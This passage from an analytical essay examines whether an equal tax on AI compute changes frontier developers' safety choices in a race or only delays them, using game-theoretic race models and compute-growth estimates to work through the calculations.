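# Does an equal compute tax change safety choices in an AI race, or only delay it?

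## The race, the tax and the claim that safety choices stay the same

In an AI race, developers of artificial intelligence compete to reach some level of capability first. The winner gains far more than the rest, and a developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A compute tax is a tax on the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to build and run AI systems, together called compute. The neutrality claim is that a tax that raises every developer's cost of compute by the same proportion slows all of them without changing their relative positions, and so gives none of them a reason to take more or fewer precautions. If the claim is right, the tax only causes delay, but if it is wrong, the tax could also make developers more or less careful.

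### Why developers who want to be first may cut precautions

Capability means how far a developer has advanced toward the technology that decides the race. Precautions slow gains in capability, because engineers who test one model for dangerous behaviour are not training the next, and waiting for tests delays a release. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that each week a company holds back, rivals can bring out a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allowed for this pressure in 2025 when it changed its safety framework so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Even so, Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking.

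A race model describes this pressure mathematically. The modeller lists the developers, the safety choices open to each, a rule that turns those choices into chances of winning, and a payoff for each outcome. A safety choice is the precautions a developer takes, or the share of resources it gives to safety, knowing that this will slow it down. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

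Two players in an AI race can both end up unsafe even though each would do better if both were safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that can be simplified to two players, each either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Two safe players expect a payoff of 59 each. An unsafe player facing a safe rival expects 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and the rival gets 5.4. Two unsafe players expect 68 each if they escape disaster. If the probability p of a disaster that wipes out an unsafe player's payoff is, for illustration, 0.3, going unsafe against a safe rival is worth 0.7 × 121.6, or about 85. That is more than 59, so each player has a reason to go unsafe. Both then expect about 48, but a player who turns safe alone gets only 5.4. Both players being unsafe is the only equilibrium when p is below about 0.515, and both being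 safe is the only one when p is above about 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

### How a compute tax works

A symmetric compute tax charges every developer the same rate, τ, so a unit of compute that cost r before the tax costs r(1 + τ) after it. At a rate of 25 percent, a developer with a fixed budget can buy 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the compute it bought before. Two developers that could buy 100 and 60 units can now buy 80 and 48, so the ratio between them is still five to three.

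Actual proposals are more complicated than a single rate, and they differ in what they tax and who pays. The critic's essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* uses the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's distinction between a tax on the stock of equipment, such as chips and training clusters, and a tax on the flow of its use. According to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a flow tax would most likely count tokens, the small units of data in which AI firms measure and sometimes price computing, and either data-centre operators or AI users could pay it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres' electricity and gross receipts, tariffs on AI chips and taxes on tokens, with different payers for each kind.

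Adding a tax to the two-player game illustrates how such a tax could be neutral and how it could fail to be. Suppose the tax costs each player 10, whether it plays safe or unsafe. At p = 0.3, playing unsafe against a safe rival is then worth 75 instead of 85, and playing safe is worth 49 instead of 59. The difference between the two is unchanged, so unsafe play is still the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515. Now suppose that safe play takes more compute, so that a safe player pays 10 and an unsafe one pays 4. The threshold rises to about 0.56, which makes unsafe play the only equilibrium over a wider range of p, even though both players face the same tax rate.

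### The claim in four premises

Set out in full, the neutrality claim needs four premises.

1. *The tax is equal for all.* Every developer pays r(1 + τ) for compute that used to cost r, and none has a cheaper way round.
2. *Only relative capability decides who wins.* A developer's chances depend on how it compares with its rivals, and a general slowdown does not touch them.
3. *The prize is fixed.* The winner gains the same with the tax as without it, and no developer's choice alters the amount.
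4. *Safety does not depend on the amount of compute.* A given safety choice protects equally well whether the developer has a great deal of compute or little.

Therefore the taxed race has the same equilibrium safety choices as the untaxed one.

A developer considering whether to cut a precaution weighs better odds of winning the race against the added danger. By premises 1 and 2, the cut improves its odds by as much as it did before the tax. By premise 3, those odds are worth as much as before, and by premise 4, the added danger is also the same. Every developer's comparison therefore comes out as it did before, so the tax neither removes nor adds equilibria.

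The word "relative" in premise 2 is ambiguous, and the tax has to preserve whichever comparison between rivals decides the race. Modellers turn capabilities into chances of winning with a formula called a contest success function, and the common formulas compare rivals differently. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, divide a developer's capability by the sum of everyone's, so the ratio is decisive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the odds depend on the size of the frontrunner's advantage. If capability is proportional to compute, the two developers above start at 100 and 60 and end at 80 and 48. The ratio formula gives the leader a 62.5 percent chance both times. But the gap shrinks from 40 to 32, so under a formula based on the gap, the laggard's chances improve.

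There is a similar distinction in premise 4, between the share of compute used for safety and the amount. A developer that reserves a fifth of its compute for safety work has 20 units for it out of 100 before the tax, and 16 out of 80 after. The share is the same, but whether its systems are as safe as before depends on whether 16 units can achieve what 20 did.

### Three things that can stay the same

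"The tax changes nothing about safety" can mean that each developer's odds of winning, each developer's safety choice, or the probability of disaster stays the same. The neutrality claim is about the safety choice, and the argument for it is based on the odds of winning. The probability of disaster can still fall or rise when the other two stay the same.

The clearest numbers come from an economist's model of a common rule on research, which differs from a tax but also slows all the labs together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs during a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they put half their compute into capability research. Gan then calculates the common research share that would be best for the three labs jointly,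 once with at most twelve months of added delay and once with no limit.

| | Takeoff period | Each lab's odds of the prize | Compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 1/3 | 5% | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 1/3 | 5% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 1/3 | 5% | 6% |

The odds and the safety share are the same in every row, but the probability of catastrophe falls by more than nine tenths because safety knowledge in this model builds up month by month, so slower labs know more when they reach each dangerous stage. Without that learning, delay would raise the probability of catastrophe, because it would only lengthen the time during which something can go wrong. The numbers show what is possible but are weak as a forecast. Gan assumes a fixed safety share of 5 percent, and the 75 percent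 is a judgement borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

When Gan imposes a 25 percent safety share on every racing lab, each lab's chance of winning stays at one third, but the probability of catastrophe drops to 53.6 percent. It would drop further if the labs did not respond by racing harder.

People who fully accept the neutrality claim can still disagree about the tax, because some may think the added months are worth having while others think they only lengthen exposure.

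### Where the claim comes from

The claim that an equal compute tax leaves safety choices unchanged is a result of formal race models under particular assumptions, not a doctrine of any school of thought. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model set the pattern for much of the later work, includes no tax and assigns each team's capability at random. Jensen and colleagues include a price on compute. In their model, raising that price increases safety under some conditions and reduces it under others, and safety stays the same only at the boundary between them.

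Gan comes nearest to stating the claim, observing that if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's odds would change. But that observation concerns odds, not the safety choices labs would then make. Other recent work points away from neutrality. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the decisive technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the size of the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when rival firms will agree to slow down together, and finds that whether they race depends on the level of danger. The claim is therefore a special case, and a reader who meets it in debate can fairly ask which model it comes from.

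### Slowing down and taxing compute in late 2026

The question has become practical because two once-separate debates now overlap. One is about slowing frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear within a jurisdiction. It gives four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for openly published safety work, a ceiling on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, and a maximum level of risk policed by outside assessors. On 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping the share of compute that goes to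 capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI-driven AI progress, by a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the newest call for a slowdown on 30 November. His outline of legislation, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, includes government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. Amodei rejects a full pause, while Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, thinks slowing down is not enough. The measures on both sides are limits, waits and bans rather than prices.

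The other debate is about money. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. Only the first is a reason to use the tax to slow AI development. They also note an advantage for anyone who wants to do that, which is that the US Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, while much other legislation needs 60 Senate votes. The president could still veto the bill, and Donald Trump opposes pacing, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

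Several proposed bills fit the theory badly. Senator Mark Kelly's puts a price on "computational processing" and defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which the columnist Leahey (2026) finds odd. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross revenue of data centres at a rate still to be set, with a higher rate for those that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). The draft deliberately taxes some operators more than others, which breaks premise 1. It still matters because Wyden is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027, and the law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), expects parts of it to be easy to enact even if the whole fails.

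Critics mostly object to the cost of slowing AI. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that governments should help workers adjust and leave the pace of development alone. Reason Foundation repeats Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of the tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a tax heavy enough to slow AI a lot would shrink its own base, so one that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow it. None of these objections is about whether the tax would make developers more careful. In his own summary of the 2023 model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen does not consider changing prices alone an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks payments tied to conduct, such as a discount for developers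 who pass a safety audit, would probably do much better.

The first step in testing the claim is to consider the length of the delay, because a tax that delays developers by two weeks is a different policy from one that delays them by two years, even if neither changes safety choices. Premise 2 comes next, first in races where chance fixes each developer's capability and then in races where developers buy it. Premise 4 follows, for the case where safety work also needs the taxed compute, and then premise 3, along with the ways a tax might change the value of winning. After that come the things that do not slow down with the developers, which bear most directly on the probability of disaster. Premise 1 is last, because whether a single rate raises every developer's costs equally depends on the details of the actual tax.

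## Converting an equal tax into months of delay

How long an equal tax delays developers, and whether it delays them all by the same amount, depends on how their compute grows. If compute grows steadily, the tax makes every developer arrive the same number of months later. If compute does not grow, the tax multiplies every arrival time by the same factor, which widens the gaps between rivals.

### Flat budgets and growing budgets

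Suppose a developer needs K units of compute in total to reach the decisive technology and spends B dollars a month on compute, at a price of r per unit. It buys B/r units a month and arrives after T = Kr/B months. A tax at rate τ raises the price to r(1 + τ), so the developer arrives after T(1 + τ) months. A 50 percent tax delays the leader's arrival from 24 months to 36 and the rival's from 30 months to 45. The rival still takes 1.25 times as long as the leader, but the leader's head start grows from six months to nine.

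Now suppose that success depends on the size of the largest training run a developer can afford, and that this size grows exponentially at rate g, from C₀ today. The developer needs a run of size A. Without a tax it gets there when C₀e^(gT) = A, so T = ln(A/C₀)/g. A tax divides the affordable run by 1 + τ at every date, and the developer has to wait until growth makes up the difference:

delay = ln(1 + τ)/g

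An equal compute tax at rate τ delays a developer by 12 × ln(1 + τ)/ln G months, where G is the yearly growth factor. The delay is the same whether the developer is close to the goal or far from it. At 5x growth a year, a 50 percent tax causes a delay of 12 × 0.405/1.609, or about 3.0 months. Two developers who would have arrived at 24 and 30 months instead arrive at 27 and 33, still six months apart. A 100 percent tax causes a delay of about 5.2 months, which is less than twice as long, because the delay rises with the logarithm of the price.

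No tax can preserve both the gap in months between developers and the ratio of their arrival times, unless they would have arrived at the same time anyway. A modeller who calls a tax neutral therefore has to say whether the gap or the ratio determines the outcome of the race.

The formula also assumes that the tax lowers the level of compute once and leaves its growth rate unchanged. If legislators instead start the tax near zero and raise 1 + τ by 20 percent a year, the rate is 20 percent after one year and 44 percent after two, and compute grows more slowly throughout. Arrivals at 24 and 30 months then move to about 27.1 and 33.8 months, which widens the gap from 6 months to about 6.7. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also finds longer delays for more distant milestones, even without a tax. It assumes that the length of task an AI can complete grows in proportion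 to the growth of compute, and applies OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows.

### When developers have already bought part of the compute

Many cases lie between a flat budget and a steadily growing training run. If a developer has to accumulate a fixed total, and its monthly purchases grow at rate g, the taxed arrival time T′ follows from the untaxed one:

T′ = ln[1 + (1 + τ)(e^(gT) − 1)]/g

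With no growth this reduces to the proportional stretch, and with fast growth and a distant goal it approaches the uniform delay. A 50 percent tax has these effects on developers due at 24 and 30 months:

| Yearly growth in purchases | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 months | 45.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 1.2x | 33.4 months | 41.1 months | 7.7 months |
| 5x | 26.9 months | 33.0 months | 6.1 months |

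At today's growth rates, treating the tax as a uniform delay is a good approximation for goals two years away but a poor one for goals only months away. Suppose the leader is two months from its goal, its rival is eight months away, and compute purchases grow 5x a year. The tax applies only to compute they have yet to buy, and the leader needs little more. With the tax, the leader reaches its goal after 2.8 months and the rival after 10.1, so the gap grows from 6 months to 7.3. A tax imposed late in the race therefore favours whoever is ahead.

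Extra compute may also have diminishing returns. A 100 percent tax halves the research compute that a fixed budget can buy. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), halving research compute delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 4.1 months instead of doubling the takeoff's length.

### The delay at current growth rates

The length of the delay depends on which estimate of compute growth one uses. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Estimates for shorter periods are much less certain. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis put growth after February 2022 at 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Under a 50 percent tax, that interval would mean a delay of 2 to 12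 months.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers multiply this efficiency gain by training compute to get "effective compute". An older Epoch AI study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly 3x a year, so with training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute would grow roughly 15x a year. A more recent Epoch AI newsletter article, which gives its authors' personal views, puts software progress at around 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Effective compute would then grow about 50x a year.

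The delays below come from putting Epoch's growth rates into the formula, with the ranges in brackets. Epoch itself does not calculate the effect of a tax. In the last row, training compute stays at 5x and only software progress varies.

| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay from a 50% tax | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.49x (1.36x–1.66x) | 12.2 months (9.6–15.8) | 20.9 months (16.4–27.1) |
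| Training compute | 5x (4x–6x) | 3.0 months (2.7–3.5) | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) |
| Training compute and software, older estimate | 15x (9x–26x) | 1.8 months (1.5–2.2) | 3.1 months (2.5–3.8) |
| Training compute and software, newer estimate | 50x (10x–250x) | 1.2 months (0.9–2.1) | 2.1 months (1.5–3.6) |

Some estimates of software progress are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. At 60x a year, a 50 percent tax would cause a delay of less than a month.

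But the short delays in the last two rows assume, perhaps wrongly, that software improves at the same pace whatever the tax does. The newsletter article describes evidence that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If all software gains came from scale in this way, a tax that shrank training runs would shrink the gains too. Developers would then need as much training compute as without the tax to reach a given level of effective compute, and the delay would go back to 3.0 months. The article also attributes much of the progress to better data, which would put the delay from a 50 percent tax between 1.2 and 3.0 months.

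Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stop lengthening and developers don't add extra chips to compensate, 5x annual growth would fall to about 3.6x, and a 50 percent tax would cause a delay of 3.8 months.

The first row of the table is for a developer whose budget has stopped growing, so that only better chips help it. A 50 percent tax undoes about a year of chip improvement for this developer, but that figure is an average, and the pace of improvement has varied. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A 50 percent tax would delay the developer by about seven years at the slower pace and seven months at the faster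 one. Developers taxed at the same rate would therefore lose different amounts of time if they were due to arrive in different periods.

### Developers that grow at different speeds

An equal tax delays all developers by the same amount only if their compute grows at the same rate. Under a 50 percent tax, a developer whose compute grows 5x a year loses about 3.0 months, and one whose compute grows 3x a year loses about 4.4. If the faster-growing developer was due at 24 months and the slower-growing one at 30, they now arrive at 27.0 and 34.4, and the gap widens from 6 months to 7.4. If the slower-growing developer was ahead instead, the arrivals are 28.4 and 33.0, and the gap shrinks to 4.6 months. A slower-growing leader that was less than 1.4 months ahead would lose its lead.

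This difference arises even when both developers pay the same price for compute, so it is separate from any differences in their costs. It is also likely in practice. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing their compute faster than the world as a whole, helped by rapid growth in revenue and funding. An equal tax would probably delay them by fewer months than it would delay a rival whose compute grew at the world's pace.

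### Developers that spend more to win the time back

All these figures assume a developer spends as much with the tax as it would have without it. If it raises its spending by a factor m, the delay becomes ln[(1 + τ)/m]/g. Under a 50 percent tax and 5x growth, spending 20 percent more reduces the delay from 3.0 months to 1.7, and spending 50 percent more removes it.

That is a large increase in dollars, but Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5x a year, and at that pace a budget grows by half in 3.9 months. A developer could cancel the tax by bringing its spending plans forward by about four months. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. The growth rates are consistent with this, since multiplying 3.5x by the 1.49x improvement in chips gives 5.2x, close to the observed 5x.

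The tax delays developers unequally if one can raise more money to offset it than the other. If the leader in the 24-and-30-month race offsets the tax in full and its rival can't offset any of it, the leader still arrives at 24 months and the rival at 33. If only the rival can offset it, the gap shrinks from six months to three. The tax might also lead investors to cut a developer's budget, in which case m is less than one and the delay is longer than the table shows.

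The supply of chips limits how far all developers can do this at once, because if they all bid more for the same chips, they would mostly raise the price. According to Epoch, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, half the pace of training compute, and the leading labs may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Growth in their compute would then follow chip production more closely. At 2.5x a year, a 50 percent tax causes a delay of 5.3 months. Chip makers could also absorb part of the tax by cutting their margins, so the τ in the formula should be the rise in what developers actually pay.

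### When developers choose their launch date

So far we have assumed that a developer releases its system as soon as it can. In a launch-timing game, the developer can also delay a system it could already release, and that delay is itself a safety choice.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to launch pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and has a value V, of which the rival gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Each player compares launching with letting the other launch, and because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way, it drops out of the comparison. A player launches once V reaches

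V* = I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Tan does not consider a tax, but its effect follows from the formula. A tax that raises I by half for both players raises V* by half for both. With I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 50 and nothing for the loser, the trigger rises from 12.5 to 18.75. Only the leader launches and pays, so the tax can move only one launch date. The trigger is a value rather than a date, and Tan leaves the best time to launch to future research. If V doubled every year and π stayed the same, the launch would come 7.0 months later. This is the delay formula with the growth of V in place of the growth of compute.

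The tax does not improve the leader's expected payoff at launch. At the old trigger, the leader expects 0.8 × 12.5 − 0.2 × 50 − 10, or a loss of 10, and the loss is the same at the new trigger. It launches anyway because it would also expect to lose 10 if the rival launched. Tan calls the range of values in which players launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". When the loser gets nothing, the tax moves this region upwards without narrowing it.

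Safety can still improve, because in Tan's model the chance of a safe system, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, V doubles yearly and the untaxed launch comes at 24 months. A 50 percent rise in I then delays the launch by about 5.2 months and raises π from 63 to 70 percent. The delay would be 7.0 months if π were fixed, but it is shorter because a safer system is worth launching at a lower V. So an equal tax in this game does make the players choose more caution, although their relative positions don't change.

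The two triggers move alike only if the players have the same beliefs. When one player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, Tan's trigger, again assuming the loser gets nothing, becomes [I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self. With the same numbers, a player who rates its own system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 has a trigger of 6.25, which the tax doubles to 12.5. For a player who rates both at 0.8, the tax raises the trigger by only half. If V doubles every year, the same rise in cost delays the first player by 12 months and the second by 7.0 months.

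The effect of the tax also depends on when the developer pays it. Tan's I is a cost that only the leader bears. Both players pay for training compute whether or not they launch, so a tax on it drops out of the comparison, as D does. The tax would delay when they can launch, but it would not change the trigger value at which they choose to. Only a tax on compute that a player avoids by not launching, such as that needed to serve customers, raises the trigger.

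The same distinction matters in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which models a two-period game between two firms. Each firm either launches in the first period or tests its system first and launches in the second if the test reveals no danger. Launching early gives a firm a lasting advantage in market share. The payoffs include profit and liability for harm but no development cost, so one must be added before the model can include a compute tax.

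For an illustration, let a safe system earn 1 per period for the whole market and an unsafe one cost 2 in liability. There is a 40 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, and both firms' systems are safe or unsafe together. Tests are perfect, the periods count equally, and a firm that launches first keeps 85 percent of the market. Now add a tax of 0.1 on the compute needed for a launch:

| | Rival launches early | Rival tests first |
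|---|---|---|
| Launch early, no tax | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Test first, no tax | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Launch early, taxed | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Test first, taxed | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Without the tax, each firm earns more by launching early, whatever its rival does, so both launch early, even though each would earn 0.30 instead of 0.20 if both tested first. With the tax, a firm whose rival tests first earns more by testing too, because it avoids paying the 0.1 whenever the test reveals danger. Both firms testing first therefore becomes a second equilibrium, alongside both launching early. If the firms had to pay the 0.1 for training, before the first period, the tax would lower every payoff equally, and both launching early would again be the only equilibrium.

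## Testing the claim when developers' capabilities are fixed in advance

When chance sets developers' capabilities, an equal tax can leave their safety choices unchanged or make all of them less careful. A tax that works as a flat fee, or that subtracts the same amount from every developer's capability, doesn't change their safety choices as long as everyone stays in the race. A tax that cuts every capability by the same percentage lowers safety, even though the developers' ranking and the ratios between their capabilities stay the same.

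### A race in which chance decides capability

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

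A developer gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The model subtracts safety from capability, so one unit of either equals the advantage a developer gains by dropping all its precautions. At μ = 1, the weakest possible developer can just match the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them. At μ = 5, most differences in capability are too large for the weaker developer to make up by dropping precautions.

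### How much safety developers choose

The equilibrium depends on what developers know about capabilities. Suppose first that no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one developer lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the extra chance is worth εes/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en).

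Suppose each developer knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Let safety be proportional to capability, s = kx, so that a developer's score is (1 − k)x. The developer wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. If it lowers s by ε, it also beats rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to ε/(1 − k). Setting the value of these extra wins equal to the added risk gives ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1).

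Finally, suppose that everyone's capability is public, and the strongest developer leads the second strongest by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second developer can match its score only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second developer, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second developer has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

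Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. The probabilities of disaster below hold as long as no developer reaches that limit.

| What developers know | Equilibrium safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |

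In all three cases, disaster becomes less likely as μ rises and more likely as enmity rises. Armstrong and colleagues say the case where nobody knows any developer's capability resembles AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

### Three ways to add the tax

The results below come from adding a tax to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

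The simplest tax is a flat fee T that every developer pays, whatever its safety level and whether or not it wins. The fee lowers every payoff by T, so the difference in payoff between any two safety levels stays the same, and so do all three formulas.

If the tax subtracts the same amount from every capability, two developers with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 might end up with 0.7 and 0.4. The lead is still 0.3, and a given cut in safety overtakes the same rivals as before, so the safety choices don't change. When developers know only their own capability, the x in the formula has to be measured from the bottom of the range, which the tax has also lowered by 0.2. The first developer's x is therefore still 0.9, and using 0.7 would wrongly suggest that the developer becomes less careful.

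With equal division, the tax divides every capability by 1 + τ. At a rate of 50 percent, capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.4. The stronger developer still has 1.5 times the capability of the weaker one, but its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. If capabilities are public and e = 1, its safety also falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

For the race as a whole, equal division replaces μ with μ/(1 + τ). As long as no developer reaches complete safety, the winner's expected safety is proportional to μ, so the tax divides that by 1 + τ too. With two developers and e = 1, a 50 percent tax changes the probability of disaster as follows:

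| What developers know | μ = 1, no tax | μ = 1, taxed | μ = 4, no tax | μ = 4, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 78% | 8% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 78% | 23% | 33% |

The two zeros show that the tax can leave safety choices unchanged. When μ = 4 and nobody knows any capability, both developers are already completely safe and remain so until the tax rate exceeds 100 percent. The other races lack this margin because some developers in them are weak or have a rival close behind, and equal division makes these developers take more risks.

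### Why equal division makes developers less careful

Dividing every developer's capability by the same factor lowers safety because it narrows the gaps between developers, while cutting safety adds as much to a developer's score as before. Suppose that μ = 1 and no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Without the tax, a developer that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its score by 0.1 and its chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. After a 50 percent tax, the same cut still adds 0.1 to its score but raises its chance of winning by about 15 points, because its rivals are closer together.

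Premise 2, that a general slowdown doesn't affect developers' chances, fails here. Dividing every capability by the same number preserves the ratios between them, but the winner in this model depends on differences between scores. The tax would be neutral if it also reduced the score lost to precautions in the same proportion, so that complete safety lowered a developer's score by 0.67 points instead of 1. Every score would then be two-thirds of what it was, and the same developer would win for any given set of safety choices.

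Under equal division, a subsidy that made compute a third cheaper would raise μ from 1 to 1.5. This would raise the safety of two developers who know nobody's capability from 0.5 to 0.75. Anyone who uses equal division to argue against the tax should also accept the odd conclusion that cheaper compute makes AI races safer. Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about μ, because the technology largely determines it. They suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

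Most real cases lie between subtraction and division, because capability depends on more than compute. If developers have the same compute and differ only in talent, the tax subtracts the same amount from each one's capability. If they differ in compute, the tax shrinks the part of the lead that comes from compute. Suppose that a third of a 0.3 lead comes from compute and that capability rises in proportion to it. A 50 percent tax then reduces the lead to 0.27. With public capabilities and e = 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.30 to 0.27, instead of to 0.20 as it would under pure division.

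### When capability depends on the logarithm of compute

Equal division assumes that half the compute gives half the capability. Suppose instead that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. A 50 percent tax divides every developer's compute by 1.5, which is a loss of log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, doublings. The result is equal subtraction from every developer's capability, so all safety choices stay the same. For example, two developers with 100 and 60 units of compute are 0.74 doublings apart, and that gap is unchanged when the tax leaves them with 67 and 40.

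Less extreme diminishing returns give results in between. If capability is proportional to the square root of compute, a 50 percent tax divides capability by 1.22 instead of 1.5. With μ = 1, e = 1 and two developers who know nobody's capability, including their own, the tax then raises the probability of disaster from 50 percent to 59 percent. Dividing capability by 1.5 would raise it to 67 percent.

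The logarithmic case matches the uniform delay that an equal tax causes when every developer's compute grows at the same steady rate, so capability can be measured in months of head start. Suppose complete precautions take 12 months, capabilities are public and e = 1. A leader due at 24 months, with a rival due at 30, leads by six months, or half a unit, and chooses a safety of 0.5. A uniform delay of three months changes neither its lead nor its safety.

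If budgets are flat, however, a 50 percent tax widens the leader's lead from six months to nine and raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. This assumes that precautions take a fixed number of months, as a trial period might. If the tax made them take 1.5 times as long, safety would stay at 0.5.

An equal tax can make the same two developers more careful, less careful or neither, depending on how compute turns into an advantage and whether the tax changes how much of that advantage they give up by taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues specify neither, because their model takes capability as given. A modeller who reports that the tax is neutral in this race has therefore assumed a relationship between compute and capability, perhaps without noticing.

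### When the fee drives developers out

A flat fee leaves safety unchanged only if every developer stays in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed number of developers, but if developers can refuse to pay, those that expect to gain less than the fee will leave.

Suppose that μ = 1, e = 1 and five developers decide whether to race before any of them knows its capability. Each of the n developers in the race wins with probability 1/n, and its AI then works with probability 1/n, so racing is worth 1/n² before the fee. Staying out is worth nothing, because at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The fee in this table is a fraction of the value of winning safely:

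| Fee | Developers that race | Safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 75% |
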